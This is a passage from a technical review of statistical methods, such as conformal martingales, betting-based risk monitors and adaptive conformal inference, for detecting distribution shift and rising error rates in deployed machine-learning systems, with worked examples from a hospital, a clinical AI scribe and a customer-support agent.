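for every rule τ for when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. The Shiryaev–Roberts total satisfies this because by time τ the bettors have put in τ units between them, and none of them can expect to make a profit. The guarantee on average run length follows in one line. If the alarm sounds when M reaches c, then M_τ is at least c, so E[τ] ≥ E[M_τ] ≥ c. The largest single wealth is also an e-detector, but it can never exceed the total, so at the same threshold the total raises its alarm no later. For this reason Shin and colleagues recommend the total unless the analyst knows enough about normal data to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

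The result requires neither a model of the data nor independent observations. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as the normal state and assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, equivalent to more than ten regular seasons, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where the old and new distributions are both unknown and belong to the same class of models.

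Conformal martingales fit into this framework, and restarting helped in the wine experiment. The single bettor had typically lost 98% of her money on the white wines before the red ones arrived. With the neural network, she needed a median of 55 red wines to reach a threshold of 100. CUSUM reached 10,000 after the same median number, and the Shiryaev–Roberts total reached a million after 51.

False alarms can come well before the average run length. When Vovk and colleagues set the threshold at a million and simulated normal data, the mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000. Teams that want to limit the probability of a false alarm over a known period can find a suitable threshold by simulation, because the p-values have a known distribution when nothing has changed. For CUSUM with the Simple Jumper, a threshold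 of 400,000 kept that probability below 1% over a million observations.

### Keeping the reference set fixed

Adding every new score to the pool causes a different problem. After a change, the pool fills with post-change observations, so later ones no longer look unusual. In some of the wine runs, the bettor's wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines because the pool already contained many of them. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, call this problem test-time contamination.

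Comparing every new observation with the same reference set makes the bet slightly unfair. If the scores in that set happen to be a little high, new scores will rank a little too low, and their p-values might average 0.52 instead of 0.5 for as long as the monitor runs. A bettor who notices this will keep winning money although nothing has changed. These errors cancel out over many possible reference sets, which is why a single conformal p-value is valid, but a hospital collects one set and keeps using it. Hennhöfer and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets from one that holds for the set a team actually has.

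Conditional conformal martingales provide the second kind of guarantee by taxing each bet. Liu and colleagues attribute the idea to Shaer and colleagues, who proposed it earlier in 2026. The bettor chooses a stake η between −1 and 1, and her wealth grows by the factor

1 + κ(η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε),

where ε is the margin of error of the reference set and κ is a constant that keeps the factor from becoming negative. One standard formula for the margin is ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Here n is the size of the reference set and δ is the accepted probability that the set is too unrepresentative for the margin to hold. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.043, so a steady bet makes money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that. With 100 reference scores it must differ by 0.136. The limit on false alarms also has to allow for a bad reference set. If the test level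 and δ are both 5%, the overall probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

The tax makes late changes harder to detect, because every stake costs money even while the data haven't changed. Shaer and colleagues reduced this loss with a warm-up period and a rule that sets small stakes to zero, but the best settings depend on when the change will come. Liu and colleagues' version, published in October 2026, has no such settings. It divides one unit of money in advance among bettors, one for each future observation. Each bettor holds her share in cash until her observation arrives, then spreads it over all constant mixtures of cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones.

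Because the shares add up to 1, Ville's inequality applies to the combined wealth and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts total, which takes in new money at every step, limits only how often false alarms occur. Later bettors start with smaller shares. The bettor who joins after 40,000 normal observations gets about one part in 6.5 million, which is still far more than the roughly 10^−69 that a Simple Jumper betting from the start would have left. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with the same kind of guarantee can avoid this growth.

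Their simulations agree with the theory. The simulations used 1,000 reference scores and drew new scores from a bell curve whose mean then rose by one standard deviation. When the change came immediately, the earlier conditional martingale detected it after a median of 24 observations, but when the change followed 4,000 normal observations, the median was 216. The new version caught 90% of these late changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier one. In a second test, the score was an image classifier's uncertainty. After 8,000 clean images, the new version detected the change after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the earlier one. In both tests the user chose the score beforehand, and this monitor will not detect a change that leaves the score's average rank the same, however long it runs.

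### Learning what to look for

A team that monitors text has no obvious score to choose, so it faces the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth that Zhou and colleagues describe. They try to avoid this trade-off with a betting-based test that can change what it measures while it runs.

Conventional guarantees would not survive this, but a betting game allows it if the bettor commits to each measure before the next observation arrives. At every step she picks a function f that she expects to be high for changed observations and low for unchanged ones. The next observation x multiplies her wealth by

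1 + λ(f(x) − average of f on unchanged data),

where λ is the size of the bet, 0.5 in the experiments. If nothing has changed, the expression in brackets averages zero whichever f she picked, so she can use everything she has seen so far to pick it.

She finds f by training a classifier. First she guesses when the change happened, for example by finding the split that makes the observations before and after it differ most. She labels the two groups "old" and "new" and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart. The function f is the model's probability that an observation is "new". If nothing has changed, the split is arbitrary and the classifier learns noise, which does not help her with the next observation. After a change, the classifier improves as changed observations accumulate, and she starts to win. The monitor uses the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion to combine her winnings.

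Nobody knows the true average of f on unchanged data, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with the average over a calibration set. If the classifier gives a new review a 90% probability of being "new" and the calibration reviews average 50%, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. The bettor must not train the classifier on the calibration set, because a classifier that had seen those reviews labelled "old" would score them too low, and the bettor would then win bets on ordinary new reviews.

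The substitution weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least the threshold in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, provided that the observations are independent and the classifiers are not too complex. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so a team cannot use it to work out how large the calibration set must be. Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations, with 2,000 streams per setting and no change in any stream. The average run length exceeded its target in every setting except one, which combined a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000. They chose a calibration set of 30 for their experiments.

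Each simulated stream had its own calibration set, however, so these results are averages that can hide the effect of a bad set. In one simulation the scores did not depend on a classifier and had a standard deviation of 0.22. The mean of 30 such scores has a standard error of 0.04, and in about one calibration set in six the mean will be too low by at least that much. The bettor then gains about 2% on average from each normal observation. By a rough calculation, a monitor with such a set and a threshold of 10,000 would typically raise a false alarm within a few hundred observations. Sets whose mean is too high almost never cause a false alarm, which keeps the average run length high. The problem should be smaller when the bettor keeps refitting a classifier, because the error is not always in the same direction, but a team that wants long run lengths has reason to collect far more than 30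 observations.

A classifier needs numbers as input. One option is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or image. Another is the answers to yes/no questions proposed by a language model, in this case GPT-4.1 mini. The model extracts short key phrases from each observation, and a clustering program groups them into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The model then turns these topics into questions such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" and answers them for every observation. A statistical test selects up to four questions whose answers changed most, and the bettor trains her classifier on the answers to those questions.

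The guarantee holds only if the language model stays the same throughout. If its provider changed it without notice, its answers could change even though the reviews had not. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this danger. It didn't matter much for their short streams, but a shop would run its monitor for years.

### Restaurant reviews, seabirds and clinical notes

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues built streams from a public collection of restaurant reviews. Each stream had 50 reviews before the change and 300 after it. The change raised the share of reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance from 52% to 88%. They compared four adaptive monitors. One used embeddings, one used a small set of features that a second network extracted from the embeddings, one used the language model's questions, and the fourth was an ensemble that averaged the first and third. The fixed monitors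 were conformal martingales. One measured distance from the centre of the reference data, and another measured similarity to a description of the true change, as if the team had correctly guessed it in advance.

The question-based monitor had the shortest average delay, followed by the ensemble. The monitor with the correct description was slow, even though that description named ambiance as what would change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a sentence whose embedding points in the right direction. So a team that had foreseen the change could still have missed it for some time.

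The second experiment used photographs of seabirds. In one set of streams the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble detected both changes fastest, followed by the question-based monitor. For the white crowns, all the adaptive monitors were much faster than the fixed ones. In some streams the language model proposed the question of whether the bird had a dark head, which is the opposite of the trait that had become more common but serves the classifier equally well.

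These comparisons probably overstate the adaptive monitors' advantage somewhat. All methods received 30 calibration observations, but the fixed monitors used 15 to define the score and only the other 15 as the initial pool for p-values. A standard conformal martingale adds the stream to its pool, so contamination of the pool may account for part of the delay. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with a conditional conformal martingale. They tested false alarms on unchanged streams only for the monitors without a language model, and argue from the design of the software that the result also holds for the others.

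The third experiment used real data from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and clinicians correct them. On February 25, 2026, the vendor updated the scribe's model for the rheumatology department and disclosed little beyond the date. The researchers took 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. They monitored the clinicians' edits, which were the words deleted, inserted or replaced in each draft. Each stream contained 100 notes from before the update and 150 from after.

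All the adaptive monitors again detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones, but this time the embedding monitor and the ensemble were faster than the question-based monitor. The update had altered the whole structure of the drafts. Such a broad change is easy to detect with embeddings, while a handful of questions works best when only one or two things have changed. The questions were still more useful to the hospital's AI operations team because they described the change. Across 18 streams, the language model chose 72 questions. Of these, 46 concerned unneeded content in the draft or its removal, and on average the share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60%. In one stream, for example, the share of drafts with irrelevant non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%.

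Rheumatologists also reported that the notes had become shorter and better organised. Their agreement with the monitor is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the clinicians' reports and the vendor's stated aims to define the main categories for sorting the questions. Results on the remaining questions were more mixed. The average "yes" rate on the 21 questions about clinical corrections rose from 56% to 61%, and in one stream the share of notes in which clinicians corrected or improved diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59%. This could be because the new drafts contained more diagnostic errors or because clinicians with less to delete had more time for the diagnosis, and the edits alone are not enough to tell which.

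The method is affordable at this scale, with a median language model cost of $13.59 per stream of clinical notes and $2.26 per stream of restaurant reviews. The false-alarm rates are harder to transfer to a busy system. The experiments used thresholds in a range that includes 300, and a threshold of 300 guarantees an average of only about 300 observations before a false alarm. For a shop with 1,000 conversations a day, that would permit about three false alarms daily. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but slow detection.

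### Alarms about harmless changes

The UCSF alarm was correct, but the change it detected was mostly an improvement. Staff who investigate one harmless change after another may stop taking the alarms seriously. Prinster and colleagues object to standard conformal martingales because they raise alarms about harmless changes, and propose weighted ones, which adjust to mild shifts.

Podkopaev and Ramdas add that conformal martingales can also miss harmful changes. In their simulations of label shift, the martingale's wealth did not grow if the shift was already present when monitoring began, because the shifted observations were exchangeable with one another. The model was nevertheless making more errors than before the shift. Starting the martingale on earlier data helped, but only a small fraction of runs then detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. Using a fixed reference set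 from before the shift addresses the first failure. The low detection rate depends on the score and the bet, and a monitor that measured accuracy directly would avoid it.

Vovk and colleagues respond to the objection about needless alarms. If the score is the model's prediction error, a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the errors doesn't affect the scores either, so the martingale correctly raises no alarm when the model doesn't need retraining. In the wine experiment, the martingales also grew fastest for the model whose accuracy suffered most. This answers the objection for a classifier with labels, but it helps little for the shop, which chose this kind of monitor because it had no errors to score. When Vovk and colleagues ignored the labels and scored each wine by its distance to the nearest one in the training data, the alarm came after a median of 29 red wines, sooner than with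 any score based on errors. Such a score would react just as readily to a harmless change in the inputs.

Zhou and colleagues' answer does not need labels. The instructions to the language model can specify which kinds of change matter, for instance changes in the quality of a clinical note but not in its writing style, and the questions that led to an alarm give staff a starting point for deciding whether to act. Zhou and colleagues warn that the questions may pick up something that only accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the result. Narrowing the instructions also sacrifices some of the breadth that was the reason for monitoring the whole stream. If the shop instructs the model to look only at refunds and politeness, the monitor may again miss the agent's false promises about delivery dates.

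## The case for tracking risk rather than data

Instructing a monitor to flag only changes in quality is an indirect way to look for harm. If staff can tell which outputs were wrong, they can monitor the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue for this because retraining or withdrawing a model is expensive. An alarm should therefore mean that risk has risen by more than the operator agreed to tolerate. A hospital can act on the finding that its system's error rate has risen by at least five percentage points, but learning that its patients have changed only gives it a reason to investigate. The argument requires a loss for every output, and we assume for now that operators have one, even if their labels arrive late or in batches.

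It is hard to tell which changes do harm by looking at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images in which they had blurred the digits, drawn zigzag lines across them or moved them slightly within the frame. Moving the digits is arguably the least serious change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten percentage points they had set as the tolerance. Retraining the network several times gave the same result.

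Conformal test martingales also failed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones in the simulations, even with a score based on the true labels. The share of one class rose gradually from 10% to 45% in one stream, which reduced accuracy only slightly, and from 50% to 85% in another, which reduced it a lot. The martingale's wealth behaved much the same in both streams. These martingales compare recent observations with earlier ones, without accounting for the error rate that the operator considers acceptable.

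### Two bounds and a tolerance

The operator knows neither the old risk nor the new one exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas replace each with a bound. Before deployment, the hospital calculates an upper bound U on the risk from a labelled sample. After deployment, it recalculates a lower bound L_t with each new label and raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. An ordinary confidence bound is good enough for U, because the hospital calculates it only once. L_t must hold at all times simultaneously, so it comes from a confidence sequence.

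Suppose the model made 80 errors on 1,000 patients before deployment, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It allots half of that 5% to each bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages of bounded quantities, gives

U = 0.08 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.08 + 0.043 = 0.123.

The lower bound must therefore pass 17.3% to trigger an alarm.

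Now the error rate rises to 25%. The lower bound L_t is the smallest candidate risk that the betting games have not yet ruled out, with a threshold of 1/0.025 = 40 instead of 20. If each bettor spreads her money evenly over all permitted stakes and errors arrive at a steady 25%, the bound is 12.5% after 100 patients and 15.4% after 200. It passes 17.3% after about 340. A false alarm can occur only if the old risk was above U or if L_t at some point exceeds the new risk. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

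Uncertainty about the old risk makes the monitor less sensitive. If that risk really was 8%, the hospital regards anything above 13% as harmful. But an error rate of 15% would probably never trigger an alarm, however long the hospital waited, because the lower bound would settle near 15%, below the alarm threshold. A reference sample of 10,000 patients would lower the threshold to 14.4%. Bounds that account for the variance of the losses also help. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they had a margin of about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 reference points. With that margin, the alarm in the example would come after about 200 patients.

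The method requires a bounded loss, since a rare but very large loss could dominate the true average without appearing in any sample. It allows any type of shift, but the betting bound assumes that the risk stays constant after deployment. If the risk may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which covers the average risk so far and requires only that the observations be independent. An operator can also test for a relative increase, such as 20% more errors than before, or set a fixed limit, which needs no reference sample.

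### Betting against a fixed limit

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a fixed limit and bet directly against the hypothesis that risk is at or below it at every moment. The bet is the one from the hospital's 10% game, except that the stake λ_t now depends on the mean and variance of past losses:

λ_t = (mean − limit) / (variance + (mean − limit)²).

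The stake is zero if the mean is below the limit, and it is never more than half the largest stake that keeps wealth from going negative. With a limit of 10% and a past error rate of 30%, the stake is 0.2/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.8, smaller than the stake of 2 in the earlier game.

Timans and colleagues assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that each label arrives before the next prediction. The shift may be sudden or gradual and may affect the inputs, the labels or both. Observations need not be independent, but the risk given the past must stay within the limit at every step, as in the example of the five-turn chats.

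If the risk never exceeds the limit, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the risk is acceptable. The hypothesis being tested is that the risk has never exceeded the limit, so an alarm after even a brief breach counts as correct, even if the risk has since fallen. Timans and colleagues also prove that the monitor will eventually raise an alarm if the risk goes above the limit and stays there.

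The experiments monitor decision thresholds, such as the score above which a sepsis model flags a patient. Each candidate threshold has its own game and is discarded when the bettor in that game reaches a wealth of 1/δ. When no thresholds are left, the model needs an update. The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it would not protect a hospital that kept switching to whichever remaining threshold looked best.

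They tested this on three tasks, with a limit of 10% and δ = 10%. In the first, a classifier had to identify photographs of house numbers as unlike its training data, while their share of the stream rose in steps of five percentage points. In the second, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 predicted sets of possible land uses for images from 2013 to 2017. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out, and a model trained only on data from when the compressor was healthy. In the last two tasks, the loss was 1 if the prediction set or interval did not contain the true answer.

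The betting monitor raised its alarm an average of 563 observations after the risk passed the limit in the first task, 262 in the second and 1,416 in the third. Timans and colleagues also tested a wealth process close to the one behind some of Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds. Its delays were 807, 324 and 3,527 observations.

### Running average and current risk

Delays of this length are partly due to the good period before the change. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 5% for its first 10,000 patients and 30% after that, with a limit of 10%. After n more patients, its average risk since deployment is

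(0.05 × 10,000 + 0.30 × n) / (10,000 + n),

which does not pass 10% until n reaches 2,500. By then the classifier has made about 750 errors since the change, 500 more than the limit allows. If staff repair the fault a little earlier, the average never passes the limit at all, and a monitor of the running average is correct to stay silent. In this example, the wait is always a quarter of the length of the good period.

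Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running average when the risk can drift. Timans and colleagues test a hypothesis about the current risk, which becomes false with the first patient after the change, but evidence against it still accumulates slowly. They show that in the worst case the detection delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, because a bettor with a fixed stake has to win back what she lost earlier. Their variable stake avoids most of the bettor's losses, but it is zero while the model's average past loss is below the limit, so in the example she would not start betting until about 2,500 patients after the change.

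The remedy is to discard old observations. If she calculates the stake from only the last 200 patients, their average exceeds 10% about 40 patients after the change. Timans and colleagues tested such windows on all three tasks. The table compares their wealth process with a plain average that raises an alarm as soon as it exceeds 10%, with no allowance for chance. Delays are averages, measured in observations. The false-alarm column gives the share of thresholds at which the plain average raised false alarms in more than 10% of trials.

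| Task | Observations used | Delay, plain average | Excess false alarms, plain average | Delay, wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | all | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| House numbers | last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | all | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite images | last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 |
| Turbine | all | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Turbine | last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The window helped most with the turbine, which had a long healthy period at the start. It made the plain average much faster still, but also caused many false alarms. The wealth process raised no false alarms in 50 trials at any window length.

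The formal guarantee holds with a window of recent observations only if the window affects just the stake, which may depend on past losses in any way. If the monitor also calculates wealth from recent observations alone, it in effect starts a new game at every step, and δ no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version of their method with such restarts, which guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* also applies change detection to harmful shifts, but assumes a single abrupt change.

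Which risk to monitor depends on the decision. A shop that has allowed for a certain number of wrong refunds by its agent this year needs the average risk so far to check whether it is on track. It needs the current risk to decide whether to leave the agent running tonight.

### Models that adapt after deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters while it is in use. It relies on unlabelled inputs, for example by making the model more confident in its predictions on them. This can keep the model accurate through a mild shift, but under a severe shift or after long use it can make accuracy collapse to almost zero without any outward sign.

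*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to models that adapt at test time. The upper bound still comes from the original model before deployment, but the lower bound uses the loss of whichever version of the model made each prediction. The null hypothesis is that the average risk of all these versions so far is no more than the original model's risk plus the tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because each version depends only on past data. Schirmer and colleagues also propose a variant that needs no labels. It replaces the loss with another number and requires a further assumption about that number.

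A risk monitor has an advantage for the support agent because it compares error rates, so it can keep its old reference after an upgrade as long as the shop grades conversations in the same way. A change detector needs a new calibration set after each upgrade. But the risk monitor tests a running average of the error rate, so a long period of good service under one version can delay the alarm about the next.

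### Speed and the need for labels

Prinster and colleagues object that methods for tracking risk tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal martingales do, or to need more data or computation. Much of the delay comes from the tolerance. Suppose again that the hospital's error rate rises from 8% to 25%, and that a bettor knows the new rate and can choose the best stake. She needs about 23 labels to reach a wealth of 20 if she bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is still 8%. She needs about 57 if the hypothesis is that the rate is at most 13%, and about 160 if it is that the rate is at most 17.3%, which allows for uncertainty about the old rate. The earlier calculation gave 340 labels because it also used a higher threshold of 40 and the bettor did not know the best stake.

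A test of whether the rate is still 8% is faster, but with enough labels it would also raise an alarm over a rise to 9%, which the hospital had decided to accept. Conformal martingales are not always faster than the risk test. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they detected only sharp drifts consistently, while the risk test consistently detected a harmful drift in which the share of one class rose by ten percentage points every 200 observations.

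The objection about data is harder to answer. If the shop grades 20 conversations a day, it needs 17 days to collect 340 labels, while a detector that needs no labels can use all 1,000 daily conversations from the start. A fixed limit on risk at least removes the need for a labelled reference sample, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of human labels needed by adding labels from a model. Computation is a smaller concern. Updating Timans and colleagues' wealth takes a few arithmetic operations per label and threshold, although Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound for drifting risk has no closed formula and requires a numerical search at each update.

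### Risk as a hidden state

None of these alarms shows why the risk rose. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a probabilistic model that also estimates the source. The paper defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, but its monitor does not directly observe the loss. The monitor predicts how the AI system and its environment will interact, and treats departures from the prediction as evidence about three hidden risk levels, one each for the data, the hardware and the model. Bayesian updating turns this evidence into a risk rating for each component, with a measure of uncertainty. The monitor can then change how the system uses the suspect component.

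Banerjee and Raju prove theorems on false alarms, detection delay and compliance with a risk budget, each under its own stated assumptions. CENTRY's ratings must reflect real harm, whereas a bettor who sees the true losses needs no model of how the harm arises. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not determine how much each component contributes. For example, a faulty batch of kettles might raise the ratings as much as a fault in the support agent. Operators can supply records that link a behaviour to its cause, which would help make the ratings more reliable, but someone has to investigate cases to produce them. Banerjee and Raju support the proposal with proofs and an illustrative example, but these don't establish how quickly it would detect a rise in harm in a deployed system.

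## The case for adjusting to shifts and raising an alarm only when that fails

A change detector or a risk monitor leaves the system as it is until the alarm sounds. But the support agent's inputs change every week, and the shop could correct for many of these changes automatically. If questions about a new product become common and the agent often gets them wrong, the agent could answer them more cautiously without retraining. Prinster and colleagues argue that monitoring should work this way. The system should stay reliable by adjusting to mild shifts. When a shift is too severe to adjust to, it should quickly raise an alarm and help staff find the cause. Staff would then be alerted only to changes that need their attention.

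This approach requires outputs that can be made more or less cautious. The hospital's conformal prediction sets allow this because they include both labels when the model is uncertain, and generated text needs an equivalent way to adjust caution.

### Guarantees for generated text

A conformal prediction set comes from trying every possible label, which is impossible when the output can be any text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling instead. The method samples answers from the model one at a time, rejects any that are too similar to an earlier one or whose estimated quality is too low, and adds the rest to the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. An error occurs when the finished set contains no acceptable answer.

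If each sample independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, it would take seven samples to bring the chance that all of them fail below 10% (0.7^7 ≈ 8%). Real samples are not independent and their chance of success is unknown, so Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds (for similarity, quality and confidence) using a calibration set of prompts for which they can check whether an answer is acceptable. For each combination of thresholds, they test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the target. With 100 calibration prompts and a target of 10%, a combination that fails on four prompts has a p-value of 2.4%, which is the probability of seeing four or fewer failures if the true error rate were 10%. Five failures give 5.8%. The p-values must also be corrected for the number of combinations tested. If no combination passes, the method declines the task.

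They tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The error rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. The definition of "acceptable" differed a good deal between tasks. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, but a summary only had to overlap enough with one written by a person. For the X-rays, a second model extracted 14 findings from the generated report, and these had to agree with the findings it extracted from the radiologist's report. The guarantee covers agreement as judged by this second model and doesn't account for that model's mistakes.

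But a customer wants one reply, not seven. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) keep a single answer and remove its doubtful parts. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain it. The method then deletes every claim below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer. That answer counts as an error if any remaining claim lacks support in a reference source.

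To set the threshold, people check every claim in a calibration set of answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims, which is just above the score of the false claim with the highest confidence score. With 99 calibration answers and a target error rate of 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

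Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to answers from GPT-4 and checked the claims in 50 answers per dataset by hand. Most of the original short biographies contained at least one wrong claim, and removing about half of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers to about 80%. On questions typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the steps produced a similar gain. They also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average share of fully correct answers was close to the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a team that calibrated on 25 answers could be well off its target. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that any useful content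 survives.

Both methods assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Suppose the shop's agent uses claim removal with a target of 10%, and false claims survive in 5% of its replies about orders and 30% of its replies about products. If 80% of the calibration questions were about orders and the rest were about products, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which meets the target. If a product launch then raises the share of product questions to 60%, the overall error rate rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, even though the error rate for each kind of question hasn't changed.

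*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) discusses this weakness for language models that search documents before answering, and derives an upper limit on risk that still holds after a shift of bounded size. To use it, the shop would have to know in advance how far its customers' questions could shift, and a limit loose enough for the worst case would be too loose for an ordinary week. The shop could instead measure the shift and correct for it.

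### Weighting the calibration data

The simplest correction gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, attribute the method to Tibshirani and colleagues, who published it in 2019. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = probability of input x now / probability of input x during calibration.

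Product questions have risen from 20% to 60% of the total, so each one in the calibration set gets a weight of 3. Order questions have fallen from 80% to 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The shop recalculates its threshold with these weights. The threshold rises, the agent makes fewer claims, and the error rate returns to at most 10%. This works only under pure covariate shift. If the new product also makes the agent's old answers wrong, the calibration set doesn't contain those mistakes, so weighting can't correct for them.

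Real messages don't fall into two kinds with known shares, so practitioners estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs. If the training data had equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a message an 80% probability of being recent, the message's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Weighting cannot make up for calibration data that the shop does not have. The new message also carries a weight, and the method has to allow for the chance that it needs a higher threshold than any calibration example did. If its weight exceeds 10% of the total, the method can guarantee a 10% error rate only by removing every claim, which leaves the agent with nothing to tell the customer. With 99 calibration messages whose weights average 1, this happens once the new message's weight exceeds about 11.

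The 2019 method assumes that the new distribution of inputs doesn't depend on the data collected so far, which is false for a system that chooses its own data. A program that designs proteins, for example, tests a few, learns from the results and then picks new ones that it predicts will have high values. Each choice shifts the inputs towards regions where the program has little data. The 2024 paper calls this multistep feedback covariate shift, and its "agents" are programs of this kind rather than chat assistants.

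To handle it, the paper goes back to the question of why conformal methods work at all. Suppose we know the n + 1 values that the calibration data and the new observation took, but not which came last. The probability that value z_i was the last is

(sum of f over all orderings that end in z_i) / (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the joint probability density of the data in a given order. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density and each value gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary conformal p-value. Under the simple covariate shift above, the formula reduces to weights proportional to w(x). For any other distribution, the formula still gives weights that make the guarantee hold.

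These weights are usually impossible to calculate, because that requires full knowledge of f and a sum over all orderings of the observations. Just ten observations have more than 3.6 million orderings. The protein designer is an exception because its own selection rule determines the probability of each choice, which makes the weights practical to calculate. In simulated protein design and active learning (where a model picks which examples to have labelled), the method kept its guarantee when existing methods did not. The shop's agent also shifts its own inputs, for example when customers copy a phrase that won a refund, but that shift depends on the customers' decisions, whose probabilities the shop doesn't know.

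### Updating the error level online

A second correction makes no attempt to model the shift and reacts to mistakes as they occur. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The system starts with a nominal error level α_1, say 10%, and after each prediction changes it according to

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, and the next sets are larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.0005, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

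This rule limits the average error rate for any sequence of data. When the level drops to 0 or below, the set includes every label and cannot miss, so the level must rise again. When it reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

average error rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT),

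and since the level cannot move far, the difference is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT). After 10,000 predictions with the values above, this is 0.905/50, or 1.8 percentage points. Upward, the limit is even tighter because the level can fall only from 0.1 to just below 0. The hospital's average error rate would lie between 8.2% and 10.2%. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, the result puts no constraint on the distribution of the data and does not require exchangeability.

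Because this guarantee is so general, it is weak in other respects, and it covers only the long-run average. After 100 predictions, the same calculation allows an error rate of up to 31%, and the first 23 predictions could all be misses. A method that returned every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would also satisfy the guarantee, but its predictions would be useless. A larger step size shortens runs of misses but makes the sets fluctuate more. The 2021 paper also has a result about the error level over shorter periods, but it assumes that the size of the shift is known, that the data follow a particular statistical model, and that the prediction model is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) acknowledges that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and proves a similar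 result without them.

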